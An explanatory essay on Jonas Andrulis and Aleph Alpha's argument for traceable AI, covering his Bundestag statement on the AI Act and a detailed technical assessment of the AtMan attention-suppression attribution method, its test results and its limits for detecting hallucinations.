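# Jonas Andrulis on explainable AI as Aleph Alpha's advantage

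## Andrulis's case for AI that can be traced and checked

Jonas Andrulis is a German engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company Aleph Alpha with Samuel Weinbach in Heidelberg in 2019 and led it until October 2025. In those years he argued that companies and governments need AI whose answers people can trace and check. He presented explainability, the degree to which people can find out why a model gave a particular output, as something Aleph Alpha could supply and its competitors could not.

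Andrulis studied industrial engineering in Karlsruhe and worked as a consultant before founding two software companies, one of which dealt with people's role in training and validating neural networks. According to the biography in UnternehmerTUM's *Now we can't let ourselves be left behind* (2022), he then spent three years at Apple, where he managed AI research in the Special Projects Group and later for Siri.

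Aleph Alpha sold to organisations rather than consumers. Bergen (2024) reported in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement outside* that the company released its Luminous models, which handled text and images in five languages, in April 2022. Its clients and partners in June 2023 included an innovation unit of the German armed forces, a federal ministry, the city of Heidelberg and the state of Baden-Württemberg, according to Hahn in *Control AI*. Andrulis told Bergen in September 2024 that he had 30 to 40 customers and did 90 to 95 percent of his business in Germany. By then the company had centred its business on PhariaAI, a software platform that can also run other companies' models.

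Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in October 2025, planning to chair the advisory board, according to heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha*. He gave up that role too in January 2026 and has since started another company, CNTR. Deutscher's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (2026) reports that Aleph Alpha agreed in September 2026 to merge with its Canadian competitor Cohere.

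His case rests on how the technology works. A large language model is a neural network trained on text that produces an answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or patch of an image that the model handles as one unit. At each step the network uses all the tokens so far to calculate how likely every possible next token is, adds one, and starts again. The calculation uses a vast number of values fixed during training. The version of Luminous that Aleph Alpha compared with OpenAI's models in *Luminous* (2023) has 70 billion of them. No line in the calculation gives the reason for the answer, so the model is a black box, a system whose users can see what goes in and what comes out, but not why. The same procedure also produces hallucinations, output that sounds plausible but is false or made up, and users can't tell a hallucination from a correct answer by its wording.

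### Four things that go by the name of transparency

People who call an AI system transparent may mean that a user can trace an answer to the input, that the system cites a source, that the developer has disclosed the training data, or that anyone can obtain the model's weights (its trained values) or its code. A supplier can offer any one of these without the rest, and much of the confusion about Aleph Alpha comes from treating them as the same thing.

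Input attribution traces an answer back to the prompt by scoring how much each part of the prompt influenced the output. Luminous offered this from April 2023 through a function named Explain. Explain used AtMan, short for "attention manipulation", a method that dampens parts of the input and measures how the output changes.

A source citation directs the reader to a document, where the reader can check whether it supports the claim, but it doesn't show whether the model relied on that document when it produced the sentence. Luminous had an application that cited sources before it had Explain. Lumi, a chatbot built for the citizens of Heidelberg in October 2022, drew only on data from the city and gave a source for every statement, according to Aleph Alpha. The April 2023 function combined citation with explanation by marking the passages in a source that had caused an answer, as well as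 those that contradicted it.

Neither of these covers the training data. Attribution scores apply only to the text a user supplies. Eng Lim Goh of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), a partner of Aleph Alpha, raised this limit in SiliconANGLE's *Unlocking AI transparency* (2023), a segment that HPE co-sponsored. He said that Aleph Alpha had explainability, but that regulators conducting an audit sometimes also want to know what data went into the model, and that HPE was building complementary tools. Aleph Alpha published a fair amount of documentation about Luminous, but in its launch announcements of April and June 2023 it did not promise customers an account of the training data.

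That leaves open weights or open code, which let outsiders run a model and examine how it works. A widely available description of Aleph Alpha is misleading on this point. Lüber (2024), in *How Jonas Andrulis aims to strengthen Germany as an AI base*, wrote on a German government portal that the company wanted its models' results to be comprehensible and for this reason "keeps its code publicly accessible". Lehmhaus (2021), the company's head of communications, had already described its source code as open source in *In Deutschlands Zukunft vertrauen* and presented this as an expression of European values.

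This was not true of Luminous, the product that customers were buying in 2024. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open language models are, had wanted to include Luminous but could not find the model anywhere. Hahn reported in 2023 that anyone could try the models in the company's online playground with a free credit, so Dingemanse goes too far in wondering whether Luminous had ever been a working language model. But the playground did not give users the model itself. Aleph Alpha did release research, including the AtMan method and the code of MAGMA, an earlier model that describes images. A later model, Pharia, came with open weights, though Dingemanse did not count it as truly open source.

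Andrulis was more careful on this point than those who wrote about the company. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, his written statement to the German parliament in May 2023, he distinguished academic work, which must be transparent and reproducible, from commercial work, which often has to combine proprietary technology with a way of earning money. The summary of Andrulis and Butcher's undated talk *When worlds collide* likewise says that open source is vital for reproducible research but that a company must protect the intellectual property it depends on. So Luminous offered attribution and, in some applications, citations, but not open code, which Andrulis's argument does not require.

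### The argument from responsibility

Andrulis argues that people who use AI's answers, such as lawyers, doctors, bank employees and civil servants, remain responsible for their decisions, whatever software helped prepare them. He put this most plainly in *The quest for sovereignty* (2023), an interview published by msg, an IT consultancy that was also a partner of Aleph Alpha: "Even if AI gets much better, only humans can ever take responsibility." His example was finance, a heavily regulated field where a firm cannot simply refer to an AI result that no one can audit.

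Andrulis also argued that people can't properly answer for a result unless they can find out what it is based on. Someone who sees only a finished text must either believe it or discard it. He concluded that the supplier has to build the system so that a person can take responsibility, which means showing where an answer comes from and letting the customer control the environment in which the system runs. He told msg that this is "a different design principle than, say, a chatbot".

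The argument is strong because it applies even to accurate models. If a model errs once in a thousand answers, the official who signs the faulty one is still answerable for it, and the low error rate does not help identify it. Better models make such cases rarer without changing the official's position, so Andrulis could accept that his competitors' models would improve, or even that they were already more accurate than his, and keep his conclusion.

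The second step is the most open to question, because people often take responsibility for a result by checking the result rather than its origin. An accountant can add up a column again without knowing how a colleague did it, and a lawyer who gets a reference to a judgment can read the judgment. A citation is enough in these cases. A trace is useful when checking from scratch would take as much work as the original task. For example, a user who gets a summary of a file of several hundred pages wants to know which passages the model used and which it left out. The trace also has to be accurate, which depends on the method rather than the argument.

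Andrulis made this case publicly over the first half of 2023. In February he named traceability and explainability as the focus of further development, and told Aleph Alpha's readers that this was "about more than just data protection". On 13 April, Aleph Alpha (2023) launched the explainability function, and Andrulis said that it would open up critical tasks in law, health care and banking. The company described a loss of trust as the background to the launch. It said that people associated AI with a "black box", and that about half of the companies in a 2022 survey by the industry association Bitkom worried that they would not be able to understand the results. Andrulis also said that customers often hold verified internal knowledge, and that an assistant could use only this knowledge and withhold any output for which it found no trustworthy source. In the announcement, Aleph Alpha also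 promised the successful prevention of hallucinations, which is a much stronger claim than his argument requires.

On 5 June the company released its Control models, versions of Luminous tuned to follow plain instructions without examples. In Aleph Alpha's *Breaking Boundaries* (2023), Andrulis called them "the only option on the market" that combined state-of-the-art performance with explainability, reproducibility and trust. He argued that explainability makes AI support auditable and reproducible, which people need before they can take responsibility in law, health, finance or government. He did not define reproducibility, and trust is hardly a feature that one product has and another lacks. He also said that the models had matched the best on the market in evaluations by pilot customers. When Hahn asked, the company had no benchmarks to show and would not name the pilot customers, citing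 confidentiality.

In 2024 Andrulis talked less about explanations themselves and more about the customers who might want them. In June he spoke of strong demand from complex, regulated industries such as financial services, manufacturing and security, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Aleph Alpha Bets on Curated Models to Rival OpenAI* (2024). In November he told heise online that Aleph Alpha could not match OpenAI's spending and so was not trying to build a consumer product to rival ChatGPT.

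Since leaving Aleph Alpha, Andrulis has kept his focus on the person who has to decide, but that person's role has changed. In 2023 it was to inspect a finished answer and vouch for it, whereas at CNTR the person is supposed to be involved before there is an answer. CNTR's software agents are supposed to ask people clarifying questions as they work, partly to avoid hallucinations. The company takes its name from centaur chess, in which people and computers play as a team. Andrulis said in March 2026 that he wanted humans and machines to learn, decide and solve problems together (Tech.eu, *Aleph Alpha’s former CEO lures Apple engineer from US to join European*).

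### Sovereignty and European values

Andrulis started with sovereignty rather than explainability, which he did not mention when UnternehmerTUM interviewed him in May 2022. He defined sovereignty as being able to shape one's own future in a self-determined way, and he worried that Germany and Europe would become mere customers of American or Chinese suppliers. His concern was partly about money, since whoever owns the technology keeps much of the value it creates, and partly about values: "U.S. companies modify AI according to the ideas and values that prevail there." He added that he often agreed with the United States but wanted the option of acting for himself.

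This is milder than the contrast journalists drew for him. Lüber wrote that Aleph Alpha's results were to be transparent "unlike competing products" from the USA and China. The "black box" passage in the April 2023 launch announcement is also company text, and it concerns language models in general. In his own statements from 2022 and 2023, Andrulis mostly objected to the American companies' wealth and to Europe's dependence on them. When he contrasted their products with his own on explainability, he did so by implication, through the remark about chatbots and the claim to be the only option on the market.

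By November 2023, Andrulis had divided sovereignty into four parts for msg. Data sovereignty means that nobody learns or profits from someone's data without their consent. Operational sovereignty is the ability to keep one's own processes running, and he thought many organisations had already lost some of it by moving to the cloud. Algorithmic sovereignty concerns who decides how a system turns inputs into outputs. The fourth part is the ability to claim the value that one's own data and ideas create.

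Responsibility connects all this to explainability. A bank can't justify an answer it can't trace, and it can't promise that a process will work tomorrow if its supplier can switch the system off or change it overnight. Andrulis treated these two failures of control as one problem, but in practice either can occur without the other. An American company could offer attribution scores over the internet, and a German ministry could run a completely opaque model on its own servers.

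The link to values is even weaker. An attribution score shows that a sentence in the prompt pushed the answer in a certain direction, but not that a developer in California, or in Heidelberg, tuned the model to respond to such sentences that way. Customers worried about whose values went into the model would need a different developer or a say in the training, and Explain gave them neither.

### The statement to the Bundestag

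Andrulis set out the political side of his position for the digital affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, which held a hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023. He attended as an expert proposed by the conservative CDU/CSU group (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023). The hearing fell between the launches of Explain and the Control models, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

Asked what duties the Act should place on developers, Andrulis conceded that deep-learning models are somewhat random by nature, and compared them to people, whom nobody can predict or trace with certainty either. But he argued that companies using generative AI, above all in high-risk areas, must be able to meet their responsibilities. For that, they need transparency about the supplier's methods and the ability to understand and shape the environment in which the system runs. He wrote that one can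 hardly expect responsible and safe use if users cannot trace how the results of an essential function come about, or cannot run that function reliably on their own infrastructure.

Elsewhere in the same document he attacked the draft Act. His target was Article 28b, which set duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. It would have required developers to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. How, he asked, is a small or medium-sized firm to do this? It would have to have, or buy in, expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection, health and safety, at a cost nobody could foresee. He then said that similar considerations applied to three further duties:

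- to supply extensive technical documentation and comprehensible instructions for use;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training;
- to design the model for an appropriate level of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility and security throughout its life, and to have this assessed with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing.

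His reasons were mostly about which companies could bear the burden of regulation. Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million by then, which he said was three orders of magnitude less than OpenAI. Rich companies from outside Europe were calling for strict regulation, which did not surprise him because they had plenty of lawyers to meet the requirements and, if necessary, fight them in court. The draft also left many terms undefined. Standards bodies and regulators would define them, and the European Court of Justice would settle their meaning only after some years, but customers were already anticipating the rules in contract negotiations. He wanted data protection, copyright and climate protection kept out of AI regulation and dealt with elsewhere.

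At first, the comparison with people looks like the bigger obstacle to reconciling these positions, because a hospital employs doctors whose thinking it cannot trace and could seemingly use a model on the same terms. The answer is in the msg interview of that November, not in the statement. A doctor can give reasons and bear the consequences, but a model can take no responsibility, so the person using it bears all of it and needs some basis for relying on its output. Andrulis also wrote "with certainty". He was asking for as much traceability as a person needs to answer for a result, not for complete insight into the network. He never said how much that is, and without some measure it is hard to see how a buyer would know whether a product has enough.

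His objection to Article 28b is partly consistent with his case for explainability. He could think explainability essential and still object that the law demanded proof of it in a form only the largest companies could afford. What a bank may ask of its supplier for a risky use also differs from what every developer of a foundation model must document whatever the use. But Andrulis did not limit his objection to the proof. He quoted the whole clause on interpretability, which required only an appropriate level of it. A company that believed it was the only one on the market with explainability should have found this the least threatening line in the draft, and its announcements did treat the coming law as a selling point. In April Aleph Alpha said it expected the AI Act to require explainability and traceability. In May Andrulis told parliament that duties of this sort were too much for firms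 like his, and in June the company called its new models a significant stride towards meeting the expected requirement.

Andrulis's positions are hardest to reconcile on training data. He wanted transparency about the supplier's methods, which surely include the choice of training data. Yet he warned against excessive demands to document and justify that choice, and he objected to the duty to publish a summary of copyrighted material. Cost may be a fair reason for a company of Aleph Alpha's size to object, but it does not help the official in his own argument, who has to answer for a skewed result and can see which words in the prompt produced it, but not what the model was trained on.

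## How AtMan traces an answer to the prompt

*AtMan* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in January 2023, three months before Aleph Alpha launched Explain, and was presented later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Andrulis is not one of its six authors, but three of them worked at Aleph Alpha: Björn Deiseroth, Mayukh Deb and the company's co-founder Samuel Weinbach. The others, Manuel Brack, Patrick Schramowski and Kristian Kersting, worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the German research centre DFKI.

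Input attribution already existed in 2023, but it needed a lot of memory. The leading methods for transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, relied on gradients. A gradient method runs the model once to get the answer, then works backwards through the network to calculate how strongly each internal value affected the result. This requires keeping the intermediate values in memory, which roughly doubles the memory the model needs. A supplier would have to leave about half of each processor's memory idle in case a customer asked for an explanation, or run a second installation just for explanations.

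Perturbation methods change parts of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. They need hardly any extra memory because they avoid the backward pass. But the best-known ones, LIME and SHAP, would take several hundred thousand runs to explain one output of a large language model, according to Deiseroth and colleagues. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, whose gradient method was the main one AtMan was tested against, pointed out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that it is also unclear how to make a small change to a word. Deleting the word leaves a broken sentence, which the model may rarely have seen in training. AtMan is a perturbation method that changes how much attention the model gives each part of the text, without changing the text itself.

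### Attention

A transformer passes the tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every token take in information from the tokens before it. The network derives three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another token's key to get a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. For all tokens at once, the scores are

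$$H = \frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $Q$ and $K$ contain the queries and keys and $d_h$ is the length of each list. A score can be positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores $h_1, h_2, \dots$ that one token gives to the others into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

Finally, the network adds up the tokens' values in these proportions. Each layer runs this whole process in several parallel units called heads, so a large model weights the same pair of tokens differently in hundreds of places.

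AtMan alters the attention weights and measures how the answer changes. Some other methods read the weights themselves as an explanation, but the weights differ from head to head, combine in complicated ways across layers, and leave out everything else the network calculates. Chefer and colleagues called it "myopic" to treat attention as nothing more than these scores.

### Suppressing one token at a time

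The procedure starts from a target, the piece of output that a user wants to trace, and goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its loss on the target. The loss is low if the model considers the target likely and high if it does not.
2. Pick one token of the prompt. In every layer and every head, multiply the scores that tokens give to it by $1 - f$, before the softmax. The authors set $f$ to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of each score.
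3. Run the model again and record the new loss.
4. Subtract the old loss from the new one. The difference is the token's influence on the target.
5. Restore the scores and repeat with the next token.

For a target of one token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

$$L = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt})$$

For a longer target, the authors average over its tokens. If $\tilde{H}$ stands for the altered scores and $L_{-i}$ for the loss with token $i$ suppressed, the change in step 2 and the influence in step 4 are

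$$\tilde{H}_{j,i} = (1-f)\,H_{j,i} \quad \text{for every token } j$$

$$I_i = L_{-i} - L$$

The explanation is the list $I_1, I_2, \dots, I_n$, one number for each token in the prompt. A high number means the target became much less likely when AtMan reduced the model's attention to that token. A negative number means the target became more likely, so the token had been lowering the target's probability.

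Deiseroth and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target "fries". The model's initial loss on "fries" is 1.72, which is a probability of about 18 percent if "fries" is a single token. The procedure then suppresses each token of the prompt in turn, and "burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2. The paper does not make clear whether this is the new loss or the increase, but either way the probability of "fries" drops below one in a million. The model's prediction of "fries" therefore depended on "burgers" and hardly on "Ben".

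The same change can also steer the model. With a negative $f$, the multiplier is greater than one and amplifies a token. One prompt in the paper could continue towards either soccer or mathematics. Suppressing one of the two words moved the continuation away from that subject, and amplifying it had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the change affects something the model uses, because a change that only disturbed the network would probably not shift the text in a predictable direction.

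AtMan's scores concern only the prompt, though the mathematics behind them could suggest that they also cover the training data. The AtMan paper derives the method from influence functions, which estimate how a model would behave if it had never seen a certain training example. AtMan also subtracts one loss from another, but it suppresses a token in the prompt instead of leaving out a training example.

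### When a smaller score means more attention

Multiplying a token's score by 0.1 reduces the model's attention to it when that attention was high, but can increase it when it was low. Suppose three tokens have made-up scores of 4, 1 and 1. The softmax gives the first token about 91 percent of the weight, and multiplying its score by 0.1 cuts that to about 22 percent, as intended. If its score were −2 instead, it would start with about 2 percent. Multiplying by 0.1 would then move the score closer to zero, to −0.2, and raise its share to about 13 percent.

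An additive version does not have this problem. It adds the logarithm of a factor to the token's score. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so this multiplies the token's weight by that factor before the weights are scaled to add up to one. With a factor of 0.1, the first token's share falls from 91 to about 50 percent in one case and from 2 to about 0.2 percent in the other.

Deiseroth and colleagues discuss this additive version in their appendix, but they start from a slightly different observation. A token with a score of zero still gets some weight, so multiplying its score by zero does not remove it. They found the additive version more natural in principle. On images, it gave slightly better results when they suppressed tokens one at a time, but slightly worse results when they suppressed similar tokens together. The final method suppresses similar tokens together, so they kept the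 multiplication.

By default, Aleph Alpha's product Explain instead adds the logarithm of 0.1 to the attention scores and does not extend the suppression to similar tokens, according to the technical documentation in Aleph Alpha's *Explanation*. The alternative setting multiplies the scores after shifting them by their minimum, apparently so that none of them is negative. The defaults are sensible because they match the combination for which the additive version had helped, but a customer who kept them was not using the exact method whose test results Aleph Alpha and its partners published. Later research has treated the additive form as standard. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026), which Deiseroth co-wrote, describes AtMan itself as adding a fixed negative value to the scores.

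### Suppressing similar tokens together

Suppressing one token works well if the information behind the answer occurs only once in the prompt. If a contract states the price twice, the model can still use one mention when the other is suppressed, so the loss barely changes and both mentions look unimportant.

An object in an image often spans many tokens. MAGMA, the Aleph Alpha model used in the image tests, handles an image as 144 tokens, and a panda may cover dozens of them. Suppressing one patch of the panda leaves the rest of the animal visible to the model. In the paper's examples, suppressing single tokens found the object only occasionally and often marked a patch at the edge of the picture instead.

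AtMan therefore suppresses a token together with those that resemble it. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its embedding, which can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$s_{ik} = \frac{t_i \cdot t_k}{\lVert t_i \rVert\,\lVert t_k \rVert}$$

The similarity of two tokens is 1 if their embeddings point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When AtMan suppresses token $i$, it multiplies the scores of each token $k$ whose similarity $s_{ik}$ is at least 0.7 by $1 - f s_{ik}$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $f$ at 0.9, token $i$ keeps 10 percent of its scores, and a token with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28 percent. AtMan calculates the similarities once, from the embeddings that enter the first layer, and applies the same factors in all layers.

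This clearly improved the results on images. Masking tokens completely instead of dampening them did worse at every setting tested. Cosine similarity is especially justified for images because MAGMA's image encoder learned to give similar content embeddings that point in similar directions. It is less obvious that similar embeddings mark the same information in text. Two different prices in a contract may well have similar embeddings, while a date in figures and the same date in words may not.

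### Test results from 2023

For text, Deiseroth and colleagues used SQuAD, a collection of paragraphs with questions whose answers people have marked in the text. It contains 536 paragraphs and 107,785 question-answer pairs. The paragraphs average about 153 tokens and the marked answers 3.4. GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters (values set in training), received the paragraph and the question. Each attribution method then scored the paragraph's tokens for their influence on the answer.

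The image test used 27,871 photographs from OpenImages, a collection in which people have outlined the objects, with up to 200 from each of 350 classes. For each photograph, the 6-billion-parameter version of MAGMA completed the sentence "This is a picture of". A good method should give high scores to the patches inside the outline of the object named.

The AtMan paper measures precision and recall, using definitions adapted to continuous scores. Precision is the share of the total score that falls on the marked tokens. Recall is the average score of the marked tokens as a percentage of the highest score anywhere in the input. The paper compares AtMan with the method of Chefer and colleagues and with several general gradient methods, including input × gradient and integrated gradients. Input × gradient multiplies each input value by its effect on the output. Integrated gradients averages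 that effect over many steps between a blank input and the real one.

| Method | SQuAD precision | SQuAD recall | OpenImages precision | OpenImages recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 93.4 | 65.5 | 15.7 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 72.7 | 96.6 | 58.3 | 11.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 87.1 | 60.5 | 10.7 |
| Input × gradient | 51.7 | 91.8 | 59.1 | 10.8 |

On text, AtMan and the method of Chefer and colleagues perform about equally well. AtMan is one point ahead on precision and about three behind on recall. Its lead in precision grows to 81.8 against 77.5 if one leaves out the most extreme quarter of cases at each end, but a one-point lead is too small to justify the paper's phrase for the precision results, "thoroughly outperforms". Both methods find the answer. Giving every token the same score would yield a precision of only about 2 percent, because the marked answers make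 up about that much of the text.

AtMan's lead on images is larger, at five points over the next best method. But the outlined objects cover 56 percent of the picture on average, so giving every patch the same score would already yield a precision of about 56. On MAGMA, the gradient methods barely improved on that baseline, and AtMan improved on it modestly. The low recall means that AtMan typically highlights a few spots on an object and leaves most of it faint.

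The test design favoured AtMan on images in two ways. AtMan's developers chose the values 0.9 and 0.7 by trying combinations on a random sample of OpenImages, the collection they then used for the test, but ran the competing methods largely unchanged. The method of Chefer and colleagues was also built for models that sort inputs into classes, whereas MAGMA generates text and has extra components added to its layers. On BLIP, a model with a more conventional design, that method's precision rose to 59.7 and its recall to 20.2. AtMan still did better, with 64.6 and 26.4, so its lead on images does not depend on MAGMA alone.

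Precision fell slightly as the model grew, from 65.5 at 6 billion parameters to 64.8 at 13 billion and 63.6 at 30 billion, even though the larger models were a little better at their tasks. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that a more complex model may have a more complex explanation, and do not expect the match with human judgement to improve with size. The labels mark where people see the answer, which may not be what the model relied on, so the test can't show whether the attributions got worse or the larger models used other parts of the picture. None of the published tests used Luminous, whose largest version was more than twice the size of the largest model here.

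The appendix adds some practical limits. AtMan worked better on language models tuned for chat, probably because their training teaches them to rely on the text in the prompt. A model that answers from what it learned in training will hardly react when a token in the prompt is suppressed. Tracing an answer to a picture and a question together worked best when the answer was more than yes or no. The method also has to change attention scores throughout the network. Changing them in only one layer gave weaker results, which the paper attributes to the connections that carry information past each attention step.

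### Memory and time

AtMan's clearest advantage is its low memory use. In tests on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, it needed about as much memory as an ordinary run of the model, even with prompts of 1,024 tokens. The method of Chefer and colleagues needed more than twice as much and ran out of memory with larger models or longer prompts. A version trimmed to save memory still failed at 34 billion parameters. According to Aleph Alpha's *AtMan*, the page that hosts the published code, the AtMan example for images runs on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, whereas the examples for Chefer and colleagues' method and most of the other gradient methods need an A100.

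AtMan saves memory but takes more time, because it needs one run for every token it scores. A full explanation of a 1,024-token prompt takes 1,024 runs on top of the original one. In a more practical test, AtMan explained all 144 tokens of an image in a prompt of about 165 tokens. This took between one and three seconds, roughly ten times as long as the method of Chefer and colleagues, even though AtMan processed 16 runs at once. The AtMan paper's statement that explanations come "at almost no extra cost" is therefore true only of memory. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a competing method that needs a single backward pass, likewise classes AtMan with the approaches that use little memory but need many runs.

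The runs don't depend on one another, so a supplier with idle processors can do them all at once and bring the wait below a second. This doesn't reduce the amount of computing, but AtMan can do that by suppressing a whole chunk of text at a time. Deiseroth and colleagues tried this on an employment contract of about 500 tokens, which they split at full stops, commas, line breaks and the word "and". When asked for the hourly pay, the model gave the right figure, and AtMan highlighted the passage containing it. AtMan also found the passage with the date when the question asked for it in another format, and it was not misled by a question that the contract did not answer. These few examples are not a benchmark, but they are much closer to the work of Aleph Alpha's customers than examples that use pictures of pandas.

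Unless the customer chose otherwise, Explain scored the prompt by whichever unit (token, word, sentence or paragraph) brought the number of scores closest to 30. For a long document, that would probably be sentences. Scoring larger units takes less computation, but a score for a whole sentence doesn't show which name or figure in it influenced the answer.

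## Whether a traced answer is a trustworthy one

Aleph Alpha promises to prevent hallucinations, and its product documentation gives a rule for identifying them based on how much a supplied text influences a model's answer. *Explainability* illustrates the rule with two examples. In the first, the model answers a question about the text from general knowledge and the text has no influence, which the documentation describes as a sign of a hallucination. In the second, the text contains the answer and has a strong influence, so "we can assume that the answer is not a hallucination".

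An attribution score depends only on how the model behaves, not on whether its answer is true. The rule therefore works only to the extent that answers drawn from the text are true and answers drawn from training are false.

### Four answers about one contract

Suppose a user gives a model an employment contract with a company in Heidelberg. The contract sets a notice period of two weeks during probation and three months afterwards. It does not mention the federal state or the name of the chief executive.

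| Question | Model's answer | Drawn from | True? | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the notice period after probation? | Three months | Contract | Yes | Not a hallucination (right) |
| What is the notice period after five years? | Two weeks | Contract, misread | No | Not a hallucination (wrong) |
| Which state is the company in? | Baden-Württemberg | Training | Yes | Hallucination (wrong) |
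| Who is the chief executive? | An invented name | Training | No | Hallucination (right) |

Rejecting "Baden-Württemberg" does little harm. Andrulis wanted an assistant that could keep to a customer's verified knowledge, and a bank may well rather lose a correct answer than give one it can't source. Accepting "two weeks" is worse, because it gives the user a reason to stop checking. An error in the source has the same effect. If a typist had written "three weeks" in the contract, the model would probably repeat it, AtMan would highlight the passage, and the answer would be accepted.

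Many answers combine information from the text with what the model learned in training. In the contract test that Deiseroth and colleagues published, the answer depended on Michigan being in the United States, a fact the model had to supply from training, and AtMan highlighted the right passage. If the model had placed Michigan in Canada, the same passage would probably still have scored highly.

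The rule can also fail when the text and the training data contain the same fact. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on how language models explain themselves, points out that a model may rely on what it learned in training, so its prediction stays the same when someone masks the relevant input. If the contract did mention Baden-Württemberg, the model could still give that answer with the passage suppressed. The passage would then get a low score, and the user would reject a true answer that the contract supports.

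Patrick Schramowski, one of AtMan's developers, gave a more careful version of the rule in *New Tool Reveals How AI Makes Decisions* (Scientific American, June 2023). If the supplied content has hardly any influence, he said, "you should then check the results thoroughly". This is good advice for the two answers drawn from training, but it doesn't help with the misread notice period.

A trace can expose a misreading if the reader knows what the answer should depend on. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected 50 school maths problems that a model had got wrong by overlooking part of the question. In one, 20 percent of a dance class take contemporary dance, 25 percent of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model missed the word "remaining" and answered 55 percent for hip-hop instead of 60. When the researchers increased the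 model's attention to the overlooked words, it solved 45 of the 50 problems. A trace that gave "remaining" a low score might have warned a careful reader. But the researchers chose the words by hand, knowing that the answers were wrong, and a user who can already identify the overlooked words hardly needs the trace.

The rule works best for summaries. According to Scientific American, AtMan lets users quickly check whether a summary is correct and whether the AI has added anything. It is better at finding additions than at confirming correctness. A summary should contain only what is in the source, so it is correct to flag an addition from training even if the addition is true. The user has to trace each sentence separately, because a score for the whole summary would average an invented sentence with the sound ones.

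Even then, a passage can influence a sentence without supporting it. If a summary invents a figure for the holiday allowance, suppressing the clause on holidays may still make that figure less likely, because the clause sets the topic. Similarly, a passage with a negative score doesn't necessarily contradict the answer, although Aleph Alpha said at the launch that the function showed which passages did. In an example in the documentation, the prompt includes the words "French", "programmer", "favourite" and "food", and the model continues with "pizza". "French" gets the largest score, a negative one, because it made "pizza" less likely. But a French programmer can like pizza, so the word doesn't contradict the answer.

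### Burgers, fries and credit

Scientific American illustrated the main limit of AtMan with a sentence about eating a burger, which Luminous continued with "fries and salad". AtMan could show that "burger" and "like" had led to this continuation, but not why the model associates these foods, because that association came from training. The article also describes asking ChatGPT for the editor-in-chief of the magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* and getting the name of a contributor who had never been on the staff. Attribution to the prompt can't explain this mistake, because nothing in the question accounts for the name.

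The developers' best argument is that a trace of the prompt is still useful. Björn Deiseroth told the magazine that a bank using an algorithm to assess creditworthiness could check whether characteristics such as skin colour or gender had led to the result. If the word "female" makes approval much less likely, the bank can investigate an effect it would not see in the decision alone.

Schramowski went further and said that one can turn off the model's focus on such data. But AtMan's usual setting only reduces attention, and a bank that doesn't want the model to use an applicant's gender can delete it from the application. Neither step removes proxies, which are details correlated with the protected characteristic, such as a first name, parental leave or a home district.

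Suppose 100 people apply from each of two districts, North and South, and 80 of the applicants from North and 10 from South are of foreign origin. A model that refuses everyone from North and accepts everyone from South turns down 89 percent of the applicants of foreign origin and 18 percent of the others. Origin itself doesn't influence any decision, so suppressing it changes nothing. AtMan's extension to similar tokens is unlikely to help, since a district's name doesn't have to resemble a word for someone's origin.

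AtMan would give the district a high score, which is a useful clue. But the score does not show whether the model uses the district as a proxy for origin or for house prices. A single decision also cannot show how the refusals are distributed, so the bank has to compare many applicants to find out.

### Faithfulness and agreement with people

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it shows what drove the output, whether or not it looks sensible to people. In the example of the two districts, an explanation that highlighted income would look sensible to a loan officer but be completely unfaithful. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which studies models' own statements about the information they used, distinguishes omissions, which leave out information that influenced the answer, from false attributions, which name information that did not.

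The benchmarks in the AtMan paper measure only agreement with people. Deiseroth and colleagues reply in their appendix that what an explanation is remains rather undefined, and that AtMan faithfully shows which input makes the output diverge, even where this is not what people expect. They are right in a narrow sense, because every score is the measured effect of a real change to the model. But that change only reduces attention to a token and perhaps its neighbours, and removing the words altogether might produce a different ranking.

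Human agreement with an explanation is a poor measure of how faithfully it reflects the model's workings. *ICE* (2026) compared the two on GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral models and found almost no correlation. In 18 of 56 English test configurations that deleted words, the explanations were less faithful than random ones. Most of these explanations came from gradient methods, and the results do not cover AtMan.

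Achtibat and colleagues included AtMan when they tested their own method, AttnLRP, in 2024. To measure faithfulness, they replaced an input's tokens step by step, once starting with those the method ranked most important and once with those it ranked least important. If the ranking is faithful, the model's confidence falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two confidence curves, and random rankings score about zero. For question answering, they measured how often the highest-scoring token lay within the answer people had marked, and how much the tokens with positive scores overlapped with that answer.

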